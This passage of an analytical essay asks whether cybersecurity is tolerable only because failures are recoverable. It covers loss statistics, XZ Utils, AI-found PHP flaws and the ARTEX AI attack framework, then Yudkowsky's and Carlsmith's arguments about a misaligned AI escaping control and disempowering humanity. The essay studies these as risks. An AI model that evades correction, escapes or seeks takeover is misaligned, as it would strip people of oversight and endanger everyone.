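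Johansmeyer also has a professional interest in the subject. He is a reinsurance broker, who arranges the cover that insurers buy against their own large losses. He argues that exaggerated fear of cyber war keeps capital out of cyber insurance, and more capital would mean more business for brokers. That is a reason to check his figures, but they don't have to be exact for his main comparison to hold. Even if the true cyber total were three times his figure, natural disasters would still have cost more than four times as much.

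In his essay for CSIS, Lewis relies on the failure of past predictions. Experts have forecast a catastrophic cyberattack since the mid-1990s, and for over a decade somebody warned every year that terrorists or criminals would have the skills to launch one in two or three years. He compares these forecasters with the planners who expected bombing to break civilian morale and production in the Second World War, but resistance hardened and factories resumed work. Lewis concedes that past performance may not predict the future.

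Fast repair is a plausible reason for a ceiling on losses, but it works only while clean copies, working equipment and enough technicians are available. Johansmeyer lists why losses have fallen so sharply since 2008, and whether they will stay low, as an open question. Until someone can explain the fall, it is risky to assume that losses will stay low.

### Scenarios of a larger loss

In October 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is the average of three versions, and the worst costs $16 trillion. Johansmeyer objects that $3.5 trillion is more than ten times the combined cost of all cyber catastrophes in 25 years, and over 80 percent of the cost of 23 years of natural disasters.

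His arithmetic is right, but he assumes that losses have a ceiling, which is what he needs to prove. Without a ceiling, an event ten times larger than the whole record is unlikely but not absurd. The two figures also measure different things. Lloyd's counted all the output the world would lose relative to its expected growth, while most estimates of past events try to add up what the victims lost.

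Even the Lloyd's scenario is a long way from a failure that society couldn't survive. The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a loss of $3.5 trillion over five years is less than 1 percent of output over that period.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist, reaches much lower figures in his article for the American Academy of Actuaries. He and two colleagues modelled six extreme scenarios for the United States, each starting with an attack that cuts the output of one or more sectors. The model calculates how much output then falls in the sectors that depend on them, and tracks the losses until recovery is complete. The largest estimate, for an attack on hospitals, is $62.1 billion, or about 0.3 percent of national output. Eling concludes that insurers could generally cover such losses.

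The low estimate for the same hospital attack is $6.2 billion, and the gap comes mainly from uncertainty about how fast hospitals would recover. Recovery time is an input to the model, so the model can estimate what a three-week outage would cost but can't predict whether the outage would end by then.

Some of the estimates also look low. In the model, the failure of a large cloud provider costs at most $1.26 billion, but Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies more than four times that. The modeled cost of an attack that cripples the main Internet carriers for a week is $1.5 billion, about 0.4 percent of the American economy's weekly output.

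### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, but human height isn't. If cyber losses are heavy-tailed, the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the largest one possible.

Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found a heavy tail in thefts of personal records in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010). They and Spencer Wheatley found a heavy tail again in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy* (2016), this time with an upper limit. The three estimated that the largest breach then possible was about 200 million records, and expected the limit to grow by half in five years.

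Later in 2016 Yahoo disclosed that hackers had stolen data from at least 500 million accounts, and it eventually admitted that another breach had affected all 3 billion. Both thefts had happened before Wheatley and colleagues published their limit, but neither was known yet, so they had fitted the limit to data that left out the largest cases.

These studies counted records, and a breach of ten times as many records needn't cost ten times as much. But the same kind of model can show how little the absence of a huge loss proves. The standard one is the Pareto distribution:

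P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

X is the loss from one event, m is the smallest loss counted, and the exponent a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Johansmeyer's threshold is $0.8 billion, so m = $0.8 billion. A loss of $800 billion is 1,000 times that, so the chance that any one event exceeds it is (1/1,000)^a. Maillart and Sornette's exponent for stolen records was about 0.7. The table compares it with two higher values, using 25 events in 27 years, the count implied by Johansmeyer's average loss through 2024.

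| Exponent a | Chance that one event exceeds $800 billion | Chance that none of 25 events does | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 82% | about 140 years |
| 1 | 0.1% | 97.5% | about 1,100 years |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 99.9% | about 34,000 years |

With any of the three exponents, 25 events would probably not include a loss above $800 billion. The absence of such a loss therefore barely helps to choose between the exponents, although the average wait for one differs by a factor of about 250 across them.

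The smaller events on the list are more informative. Ten of them cost at least as much as NotPetya, which cost roughly $10 billion. The formula gives only about four events that large with a = 0.7, and fewer than one with a = 1.5. It would give ten if a were about 0.36. But no event on the list can have cost more than $120 billion, because total losses in the worst year didn't exceed that, and with a at about 0.36 the chance of seeing no event above $120 billion would be only about 1 percent.

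The list therefore has too many fairly large losses and too few enormous ones to fit a single Pareto curve. An upper limit on losses would produce this pattern, so the pattern is the best statistical evidence for such a limit. However, most of the large losses date from before 2008, so the pattern depends heavily on the early estimates. If those estimates were exaggerated, the evidence for a limit could disappear.

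### The rule of three

Money is only a rough measure of whether society can recover. More directly, no cyber failure in the 38 years since the Morris worm has been irrecoverable for society as a whole. If each year independently has a probability p of such a failure, the probability of 38 years without one is (1 − p)^38, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 7.6 percent.

Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, the upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Here n is 38 years, so the limit is 3/38, or about 8 percent a year.

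Eight percent is the highest yearly risk that the count of safe years, taken alone, can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual risk. A disaster with that yearly chance would happen about once every 13 years on average, so the count rules out very little.

The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is false. In 1988 the economy hardly depended on the Internet, so no worm could have brought society down, and surviving that year is no evidence about 2026. If only the last ten years resemble the present, the limit rises to 3/10, or about 30 percent a year. Most people believe the real risk is far lower, and they are probably right, but they have to base that belief on what is known about backups, repair and attackers' motives.

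### Near misses and XZ Utils

A count of disasters also leaves out near misses and how close some disasters came to being worse. Marcus Hutchins halted WannaCry without knowing he would, and a power cut in Ghana saved Maersk's directory. Chance also played a large part in the 2024 discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils.

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing data. Nearly every version of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, includes it. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, mostly alone. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The next year other accounts, apparently fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, and he gradually gave Tan more control. By 2023 Tan was publishing new versions of XZ Utils.

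In February 2024 Tan released a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The instructions that activated it were in the download package but not in the public source code, where other programmers were more likely to look. On many Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils. The backdoor altered that program so that anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the server without a valid login.

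Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first version containing it came out. That version and its successor had reached test editions of Debian, Fedora and other kinds of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers run. The distributors quickly withdrew both versions, but nobody has publicly identified Tan.

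If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor would probably have reached stable editions within months and given its owner access to a large share of the world's servers. What happened next would have depended on the owner's aims, as it did with SolarWinds. Somebody else might have found the backdoor first, since many people test new editions of Linux and can read the code, but Tan had already got past the people most likely to notice it.

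Near misses matter because a decade without a catastrophe can still have been very risky. If a decade has four near misses, each with a one in ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, the probability of getting through all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The decade would probably look safe afterwards, even though it had carried about a one in three chance of catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance for any of the cases above.

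### Judging from a world that survived

For the very worst disasters there is another difficulty, which is that somebody has to survive to examine the record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a disaster had a probability P of happening in the past, and that observers would have survived it with probability Q. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a disaster in their past is

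PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. The disaster had an even chance of happening, but only one in eleven surviving histories contains it. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this doesn't bias estimates of risk in the way people suppose.

The dispute hardly matters for cyber failures. Even a terrible one would leave nearly everyone alive to record it, so Q is close to 1 and the effect almost disappears. The dispute could matter for a failure that killed everyone, because no record could include one.

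Records of cyber losses are incomplete. Eling notes that victims sometimes hide their losses, and Johansmeyer excludes events with a single victim. States, the most capable attackers, may also have held back. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes only about $40 billion of losses over 26 years to them, roughly an eighth of his total. The record therefore mostly covers what others did and can't show how much damage states could do if they tried.

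### AI-assisted discovery and PHP2Shell

Lewis argued in part that most attackers lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe. In 2026 AI began to make lack of skill less of a barrier, though the first big test ended better than many expected.

Roughly 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. Its maintainers had known since 2024 that it could mishandle running out of memory, but they had not found a way to exploit the fault or fix it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026, and 12 days later one of its researchers had identified an exploitable flaw. Another firm, Wiz, found a second. Under some conditions the two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

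A person helped the model by deciding where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). But Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), thought the exploit was close to the limit of what people could have managed unaided.

Finding the flaw took 12 days, and releasing a fix took another 71. News of the flaws leaked a day before the fix came out on 21 October. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that PHP's foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and that nearly 73 percent of installations were running unsupported versions. *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse* (2026) compares PHP with XZ Utils and its exhausted volunteer. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* cites estimates of two million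 to more than five million exposed machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking offline any systems they couldn't fix immediately, and the Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia went offline.

Three weeks later ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The exploit had proved harder to use on live websites than in a demonstration. More victims may still appear; in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security executive Jamieson O'Reilly points out that break-ins often come to light weeks or months later. The article also reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts four days before the disclosure.

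The defenders' main advantage was that they found a working exploit early and could prepare a fix in private. If attackers find the next such flaw first, they could have weeks to use it while the maintainers work on a fix.

### Attackers with AI agents

Attackers have AI tools of their own. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, directs AI agents to search a target for weaknesses and exploit them. Its developer said it was only for authorised testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and spies had been using it since at least August (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, 2026). Some attackers went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies remain available. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) cites a count of 1,608 installations that anyone could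 reach over the Internet.

The best-known case was an attack in October on customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack enabled access to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations, but the FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) mentions only attempts to log in. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the security firm Huntress found that the attackers had compromised at least 162 of the organisations, or about 7 percent. A Chinese espionage group used the AI hacking tool ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine.

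CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that such tools rely on familiar techniques and flaws but let attackers work faster and against more targets. That alone could remove an old protection for less valuable targets. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. AI agents are cheap enough that attackers can use them to study everyone's forgotten websites and home-made programs.

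If Roth is right, the diversity of computer systems protects less than it used to. The Morris worm could run on only two types of machine because one student had to prepare everything in advance, whereas an AI agent can work out a separate attack for each system it meets. But most of the reported ARTEX cases have been data thefts, and none appears to have caused a loss near Johansmeyer's threshold.

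In an alert emailed to subscribers on 1 December, CISA asks organisations to decide in advance who may isolate a system during an attack, and to have the steps already approved and tested. Roth notes that a warning can arrive in seconds while the decision to switch off an important system still takes an hour. That hour is a large part of a three-hour intrusion. Speed has a drawback for attackers too, because ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that defenders can notice.

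In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents acting without instructions could be capable of taking over the Internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single event of that size could rival the total losses on Johansmeyer's list. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that security experts question how realistic this is, because the Internet is fragmented and the agents would need extensive resources.

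### The outages of November 2026

A string of outages hit the United States in November 2026. Preliminary findings in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) point to ordinary faults, though many people had suspected AI or a cyberattack.

Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November because of a defect that had gone unnoticed since July. A routine transfer of traffic overloaded some servers while 14 percent of capacity was unavailable. As those servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others and overloaded them too, until more than 80 percent had stopped. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide after a flood of connection attempts made its old communications equipment unstable. Investigators suspected newly installed network hardware. Airlines cancelled about 12,500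 flights. The transport secretary put the cost in the billions, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026), which would exceed Johansmeyer's threshold.

Some of the trouble came from measures meant to keep services running. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* reports that Microsoft spread its failure by redirecting traffic, and that an outage at Workday, which runs payroll and personnel systems, began during a test of its disaster recovery site.

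AI may still have played an indirect part. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports specialists' concern that AI models now find flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, so rushed maintenance causes more accidents. That is plausible, but the preliminary findings on the Microsoft and FAA outages list no rushed fix for a flaw found by AI as a cause.

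Microsoft restored its services within about a day and a half, while flight disruptions continued through the weekend. Because the faults were unrelated, each organisation could repair its own systems without waiting for the others.

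## Whether security is manageable only because its failures are recoverable

Security professionals expect systems to fail and plan for it. NIST's guide to handling incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), says that organisations can't know when the next incident will come, only that "another incident is inevitable." The aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

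The guide divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, finding out what is at risk and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. In the earlier stolen-password example, cutting the network was part of the response, and restoring files from backups was the recovery. The organisation then uses what it learns from an incident to improve its preparation.

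This cycle has become harder to keep up with. When NIST published the previous version in 2012, incidents were relatively rare, and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues say incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so organisations should often share lessons before recovery ends.

NIST is considering whether AI calls for new guidance. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists AI as a possible target, a deceiver, and a tool that makes an attacker or defender more powerful. None of these roles quite fits an AI agent that attacks on nobody's behalf.

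Premise 2 holds that living with repeated failure is reasonable only if people can repair the damage and learn from each failure. The word "only" makes this a strong claim, which would be wrong if security were tolerable for some other reason or if people could manage irrecoverable failures just as well.

### Lampson's case for undoing harm

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, asked in *Computer Security in the Real World* why nearly all computer systems were still easy to attack after thirty years of research. He answered that security is expensive and a nuisance, so people learn from experience how little of it they can get away with. People bought little security because there had been little damage, even though a competent attacker could have destroyed the data on millions of machines at once.

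Lampson compares computers with houses. A lock keeps out casual intruders, but what deters burglars is the risk of jail. Owners weigh the cost of better protection against the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of a loss × cost of recovering from it

Accepting a risk makes sense if better protection would cost more than the expected loss. People who own something expensive or hard to replace may still pay for a safe deposit box.

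Lampson (2013), in *Retroactive Security*, goes further, arguing that defenders should concentrate on dealing with breaches after they happen. He thinks "the financial system is secure mainly because almost any transaction can be undone." In *Usable Security*, published in Communications of the ACM, he suggests giving each user two separate machines. The "green" one holds everything important and accepts input only from people and companies the user can hold accountable. The "red" one can go anywhere on the Internet, because the user keeps nothing valuable on it and can reset it when something goes wrong.

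Lampson recognises that recovery cannot undo the theft of secrets. He also treats national security as a special case in which avoiding mistakes matters more, because the stakes are much higher and no police or courts can punish the attackers. His formula leads to the same conclusion for any irrecoverable loss, because the full value of what was lost then replaces the cost of recovery. When that value is enormous, even a small probability of loss justifies a lot of prevention.

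### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, makes an argument that relies less on undoing harm. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he claims that people can't build secure systems and wouldn't put up with them if they could. People get by without them because computers are tied to a physical world of banks, laws and personal contacts. For example, a forged signature on a fax seldom did serious harm because the deal also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. He recommends slowing things down where speed is dangerous and adding physical checks, such as a paper record of each electronic vote.

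In his 2019 essay "Cybersecurity is not very important", excerpted at length in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019), he points out that organisations had neglected simple protections for decades without anything terrible happening. He concludes that the threats are manageable and that gradual improvement is enough. He thinks a "digital Pearl Harbor" will almost surely happen, but that societies have come through hurricanes, a financial crash and the real Pearl Harbor.

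That comparison assumes that people can rebuild after the disaster. Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that the question was how to prepare "with maximum resiliency to recover rapidly", and he recommended regular backups that are hard to corrupt. He gives no reason to tolerate a disaster that people cannot recover from. His argument also assumes that attackers make mistakes and are short of resources, and AI agents may reduce that shortage.

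### What prevention can achieve

Premise 1, that no method ends security failures, needs a qualification. Lampson (2015) writes in *Perspectives on security* that nobody knows how to make something complex secure, or how to keep it secure as it changes. But engineers can formally verify small systems, which means they prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, an operating system of 100 million lines would take about 230,000 person-years, and probably more, because its parts interact. AI may reduce the work, but a proof covers only what the specification includes, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

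Engineers can also eliminate some kinds of flaw. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le et al., 2025) reports that memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, make up about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities. Programming languages that prevent such errors have existed for decades. Yet the Morris worm exploited a memory error in 1988, and another crashed 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Failures would continue even without memory errors (premise 1), but many continue because people haven't adopted known remedies.

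### Surviving repeated failures

Suppose each serious failure has a probability q of being irrecoverable, and the failures are independent. The probability of coming through n of them is

(1 − q)^n

If q is 1 percent, the probability of surviving 25 failures, about the number of cyber catastrophes Johansmeyer has counted, is 78 percent. It falls to 37 percent for 100 failures and to 0.004 percent for 1,000. A society that had recovered from 25 failures might think it had the problem under control, even though it would probably not survive the next 100.

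Learning can change this by lowering q. If q starts at 1 percent and each failure teaches people enough to reduce it by a tenth, the probability of coming through every future failure never drops below about 90 percent. If each failure reduces q by only a fiftieth, the figure is about 61 percent. In general, when q is small,

P(coming through all failures) ≈ e^−(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …)

where q₁ is the probability that the first failure is irrecoverable, q₂ the probability for the second, and so on. People have a lasting chance of survival only if q falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite, and a good chance only if the sum is also small.

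More frequent failures can cancel out the benefit of learning. If q halves but serious failures become twice as common, the yearly risk stays almost the same. People may also learn the wrong things. A company that gets better at blocking malicious email will have fewer incidents, but the next serious attack is as likely as before to destroy its backups.

Nobody knows what q is for cyber failures, or whether it is falling. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that defenders have no standard measures of cyber health and can't reliably track how threats spread. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes a deeper problem, which is that people often lack the information to work out even the probability distribution of possible events. One reason it gives is that claims about security are unfalsifiable. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but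 a system that has gone years without one may still be insecure.

For most cyber failures, q is presumably close to zero. For example, a ransomware attack on one hospital has no obvious way of becoming irrecoverable for a whole country, however many such attacks there are. The calculation matters for the kinds of failure that could become irrecoverable on that scale.

### Where nobody can undo the failure

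Some engineers already work on systems that could fail irreversibly. If premise 2 is right, they should rely much less on learning from failure.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology whose failures may be unrecoverable. Bellovin's *The Economics of Cyberwar* contrasts cyberattacks, after which operators can often restore crashed systems from backups, with nuclear war, against which no defence seems feasible. Designers of nuclear command systems therefore try to prevent any unauthorised or mistaken launch, using coded locks on weapons and rules that no one person may act alone. They also rely on people to check computer warnings. On 3 June 1980, American warning displays showed thousands of Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. A faulty chip had been replacing zeros with twos in routine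 test messages that gave the number of missiles. After a second false alarm three days later, engineers changed the messages and added checks for errors.

Even with nuclear weapons, people learned by repairing failures, which they could do because the checks exposed a false alarm before it could lead to war. No nuclear war has started by accident in the 77 years with at least two nuclear powers, but by the rule of three, that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

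Spacecraft engineers put much more effort into preventing errors than most programmers do. Williams-King and colleagues report that NASA spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduced bugs to 0.01 per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in ordinary professional software. That is about 4 bugs in the whole program instead of 6,000 to 20,000. Few companies would pay the $75 per line per year that this took, and space missions costing hundreds of millions of dollars have still failed.

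The European rocket Ariane 5 had the same weakness as Maersk's synchronised servers. On its first flight, in June 1996, it carried two identical navigation computers running the same program, which failed on a number too large for the space allotted to it. The backup shut down first and the main computer a fraction of a second later, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch. The space shuttle was better protected against this kind of error. Four of its computers ran the same program, but a fifth ran one written by a different company.

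Engineers can repair spacecraft in flight. Many craft have a safe mode that shuts down everything inessential while they wait for instructions from Earth. In 2024 NASA's engineers got the 46-year-old Voyager 1 working properly again by moving some of its code away from a failed memory chip, which they could do because they could still communicate with it. In 1982 an ordinary mistake in a command to the Viking 1 lander on Mars overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth, so nobody could send a correction.

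Chemical plants have separate safety systems that shut down equipment when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Under the main international standard, a system at the third of four safety levels may fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If each failure were irrecoverable, q would be 0.1 percent, and the probability of surviving 100 emergencies would be about 90 percent. Plants add other protections, such as relief valves, to reduce the risk further.

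These figures assume that parts fail by chance. In 2017 hackers installed malicious code, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Each controller had three processors that checked one another. When the hackers' code caused a check to fail, the controllers shut down parts of the plant, which led investigators to the intrusion. The checks had worked, but people had made mistakes. An inspection after a similar shutdown two months earlier had missed the hackers, and somebody had left the controllers' physical keys in the position that allowed reprogramming. The plant had a second chance to discover the intrusion only because the first failure had been harmless.

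### The DAO theft

No bank can cancel a transfer on a blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. The DAO was an investment fund that consisted of a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the payment before it reduced the investor's balance, so a recipient's own program could withdraw the same money again before the balance changed. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

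The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for about four weeks. During that time, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety, and Ethereum's users argued about what to do. Some objected that changing the record would betray the idea of a blockchain, but most of the network adopted new software, which on 20 July moved the stolen money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

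The transfer could therefore be reversed if people agreed to reverse it. The delay gave them time to agree, and the theft was large enough to motivate them. Two later losses were not reversed. In 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code, which froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people, and a proposal to restore the code failed in a vote. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, an attack the FBI blamed on North Korea. Moving the money required several people's approval, but the attackers had altered the web page that the approvers all used to check the transaction. Some people called for a reversal, but this was not done, partly because thousands of other transactions by then depended on the record.

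Cryptocurrency developers have responded with outside audits, formal verification and delays before large transfers. The continued thefts suggest that prevention has worked less well in cryptocurrency than in nuclear command or chemical plants. Yet Bybit survived its permanent loss by covering it with loans and its own money.

### Why management has been enough

Recoverability is one possible explanation of why society can live with insecure computers. Another is that people have no alternative, because nobody knows how to secure complex systems. That explains why they manage security instead of solving it, but not why the results have been tolerable. If every major cyberattack had ruined a country, people unable to secure their computers would have had reason to connect far fewer of them.

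Another explanation is that prevention costs more than the losses. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a British study in which an organisation's most disruptive breach of 2024 cost £1,205 on average, or £10,830 for medium and large businesses. A business facing a loss of £10,830 has no reason to buy software of NASA's quality, although averages can obscure rare, ruinous losses. Richard Clayton, who studies cybercrime, said in a talk reported by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) that spending on defence exceeds the losses. Losses might be much higher without that spending, so the comparison doesn't show that it is wasteful. But losses are small largely because victims can restore what they lose, so this explanation partly depends on recoverability.

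Deterrence depends less on recoverability, because an attack that is never attempted does no damage to repair. But Clayton also said that online criminals mostly don't get caught, and Lampson admits that attackers on the Internet are hard to find. Fear of punishment probably restrains governments more than it restrains anonymous criminals, because governments have more to lose. As with the worms, criminals' interest in money may have limited the damage more than fear of punishment did.

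Recoverability is therefore only one of several reasons security is manageable, and it isn't enough by itself. A bank that could reverse every fraudulent payment would still fail if it had to reverse a million a day. Repairs have kept pace with cyberattacks partly because serious attacks have been infrequent enough for technicians to finish one repair before the next attack. As computers take control of more machines, a smaller share of losses may be reversible. In *Why Internet Security Is So Bad* (2019), Schneier worries that "physical agency" will make computer security a matter of life and death.

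People can also manage the risk of an irrecoverable failure by keeping its probability low, as safety engineers have done for decades. But they can't use the usual method of cybersecurity, which is to improve a system after it fails, if the failure leaves nobody able to act. Engineers who deal with irrecoverable risks still learn by trial and error, but from false alarms, harmless shutdowns and tests. They need those smaller failures to come first and to resemble the one they fear.

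Premise 2 is too strict, since a small enough chance of an irrecoverable failure might be reasonable to accept. A more accurate version is that living with repeated failure is reasonable only if the total probability of an irrecoverable one, over all the failures people expect, is very low. This version permits chemical plants, whose engineers can test valves and measure how often they stick. It is unclear whether it permits nuclear weapons, because nobody can measure the chance of an accidental war, and people disagree about how much risk deterrence is worth.

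## The claim that dangerous AI must work on the first critical try

Premise 4 is that some failures of advanced AI would leave nobody able to repair them. The main argument for it is that AI developers won't learn enough from harmless failures, though engineers in other dangerous fields have. Developers can experiment on weak systems and survive their mistakes, but the first system capable of overpowering everybody would have to be safe already.

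### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He meant the first time they run a system so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. One of his examples is a system that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself on them. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and expected that people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked if they could go back four years and try again after every disaster.

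Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's central passage, which describes a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing it, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but they need them to work after it.

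The argument is that a sufficiently capable system, if misaligned, could take away people's ability to correct it. The system must therefore be safe the first time it is in a position to do that, and developers can't test it under those conditions beforehand because a failed test would be the disaster itself.

The book compares the problem with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) develops the comparison with space probes (ASI is artificial superintelligence). NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had flown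 earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

Nuclear physicists also know exactly how fast neutrons must multiply for a reaction to run out of control, Adler points out. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was about 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. If that ratio had been a little above 1.006, the reaction would have grown too fast for anyone to stop by hand. Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI, or how wide the safe margin is.

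The book draws a lesson from computer security, which is that intelligent attackers look for unusual cases the designers never considered. Morris did this when he sent a program more text than it had room for. A superintelligence could search for gaps in its developers' restrictions in the same way.

These comparisons are good evidence that complicated things often fail in conditions nobody has tested, but weaker evidence that people could not recover from such a failure. NASA could pay for another probe, and most victims of hacking get their computers back. The claim that people would not get a second chance depends on what the AI could do to them.

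### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found the phrase "first critical try" confusing and tried to sort out its meanings in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He notes that in one sense people make critical tries all the time. If you buy a bottle of water and take a sip, you are betting your life that it isn't poisoned, and you couldn't learn from being wrong. Nobody worries about this because the water is almost certainly safe, and an irreversible failure is alarming only if it is reasonably likely.

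People must avoid human extinction on every try, so it is also trivially true that they must avoid it on the first. An AI system that turned out to be safe would probably have a more powerful successor, which would have to be safe too.

Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in settings that were less dangerous but similar enough for them to learn what they needed. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no safe setting would be similar enough. That claim is separate from the claim that a disaster would be irreversible, and it needs its own evidence.

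A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes a critical try from a deadline. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, people may have time to send one mission, see what happened and send another, but they are limited by how much they can do before it arrives. Building a superintelligence could itself rule out a second attempt, because the system could stop people from building another one.

Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to say when this becomes possible. An AI system has one if any attempt it made to kill or disempower all humans would succeed. From then on, people's survival depends on what the system chooses to do. SolarWinds' customers depended on the Russian spies' choices in much the same way.

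There may be no clear moment when the first critical try happens. The probability that a takeover attempt would succeed might rise gradually from one system to the next. Unlike NASA, which knew its launch date, AI developers could pass the point of no return without noticing.

It isn't certain that any single system will ever have such an advantage. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who fully expects an AI system to escape from a laboratory someday, spread across the Internet like a virus and do significant damage. But Lee doubts that it could kill everyone, partly because he doubts that its intelligence would make that much difference. The Morris worm also spread beyond its author's control, and administrators removed it within days. An AI that could rewrite itself, copy itself to new machines and hinder the clean-up would be much harder to remove, but it would still need some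 way to overpower the people who weren't using those machines.

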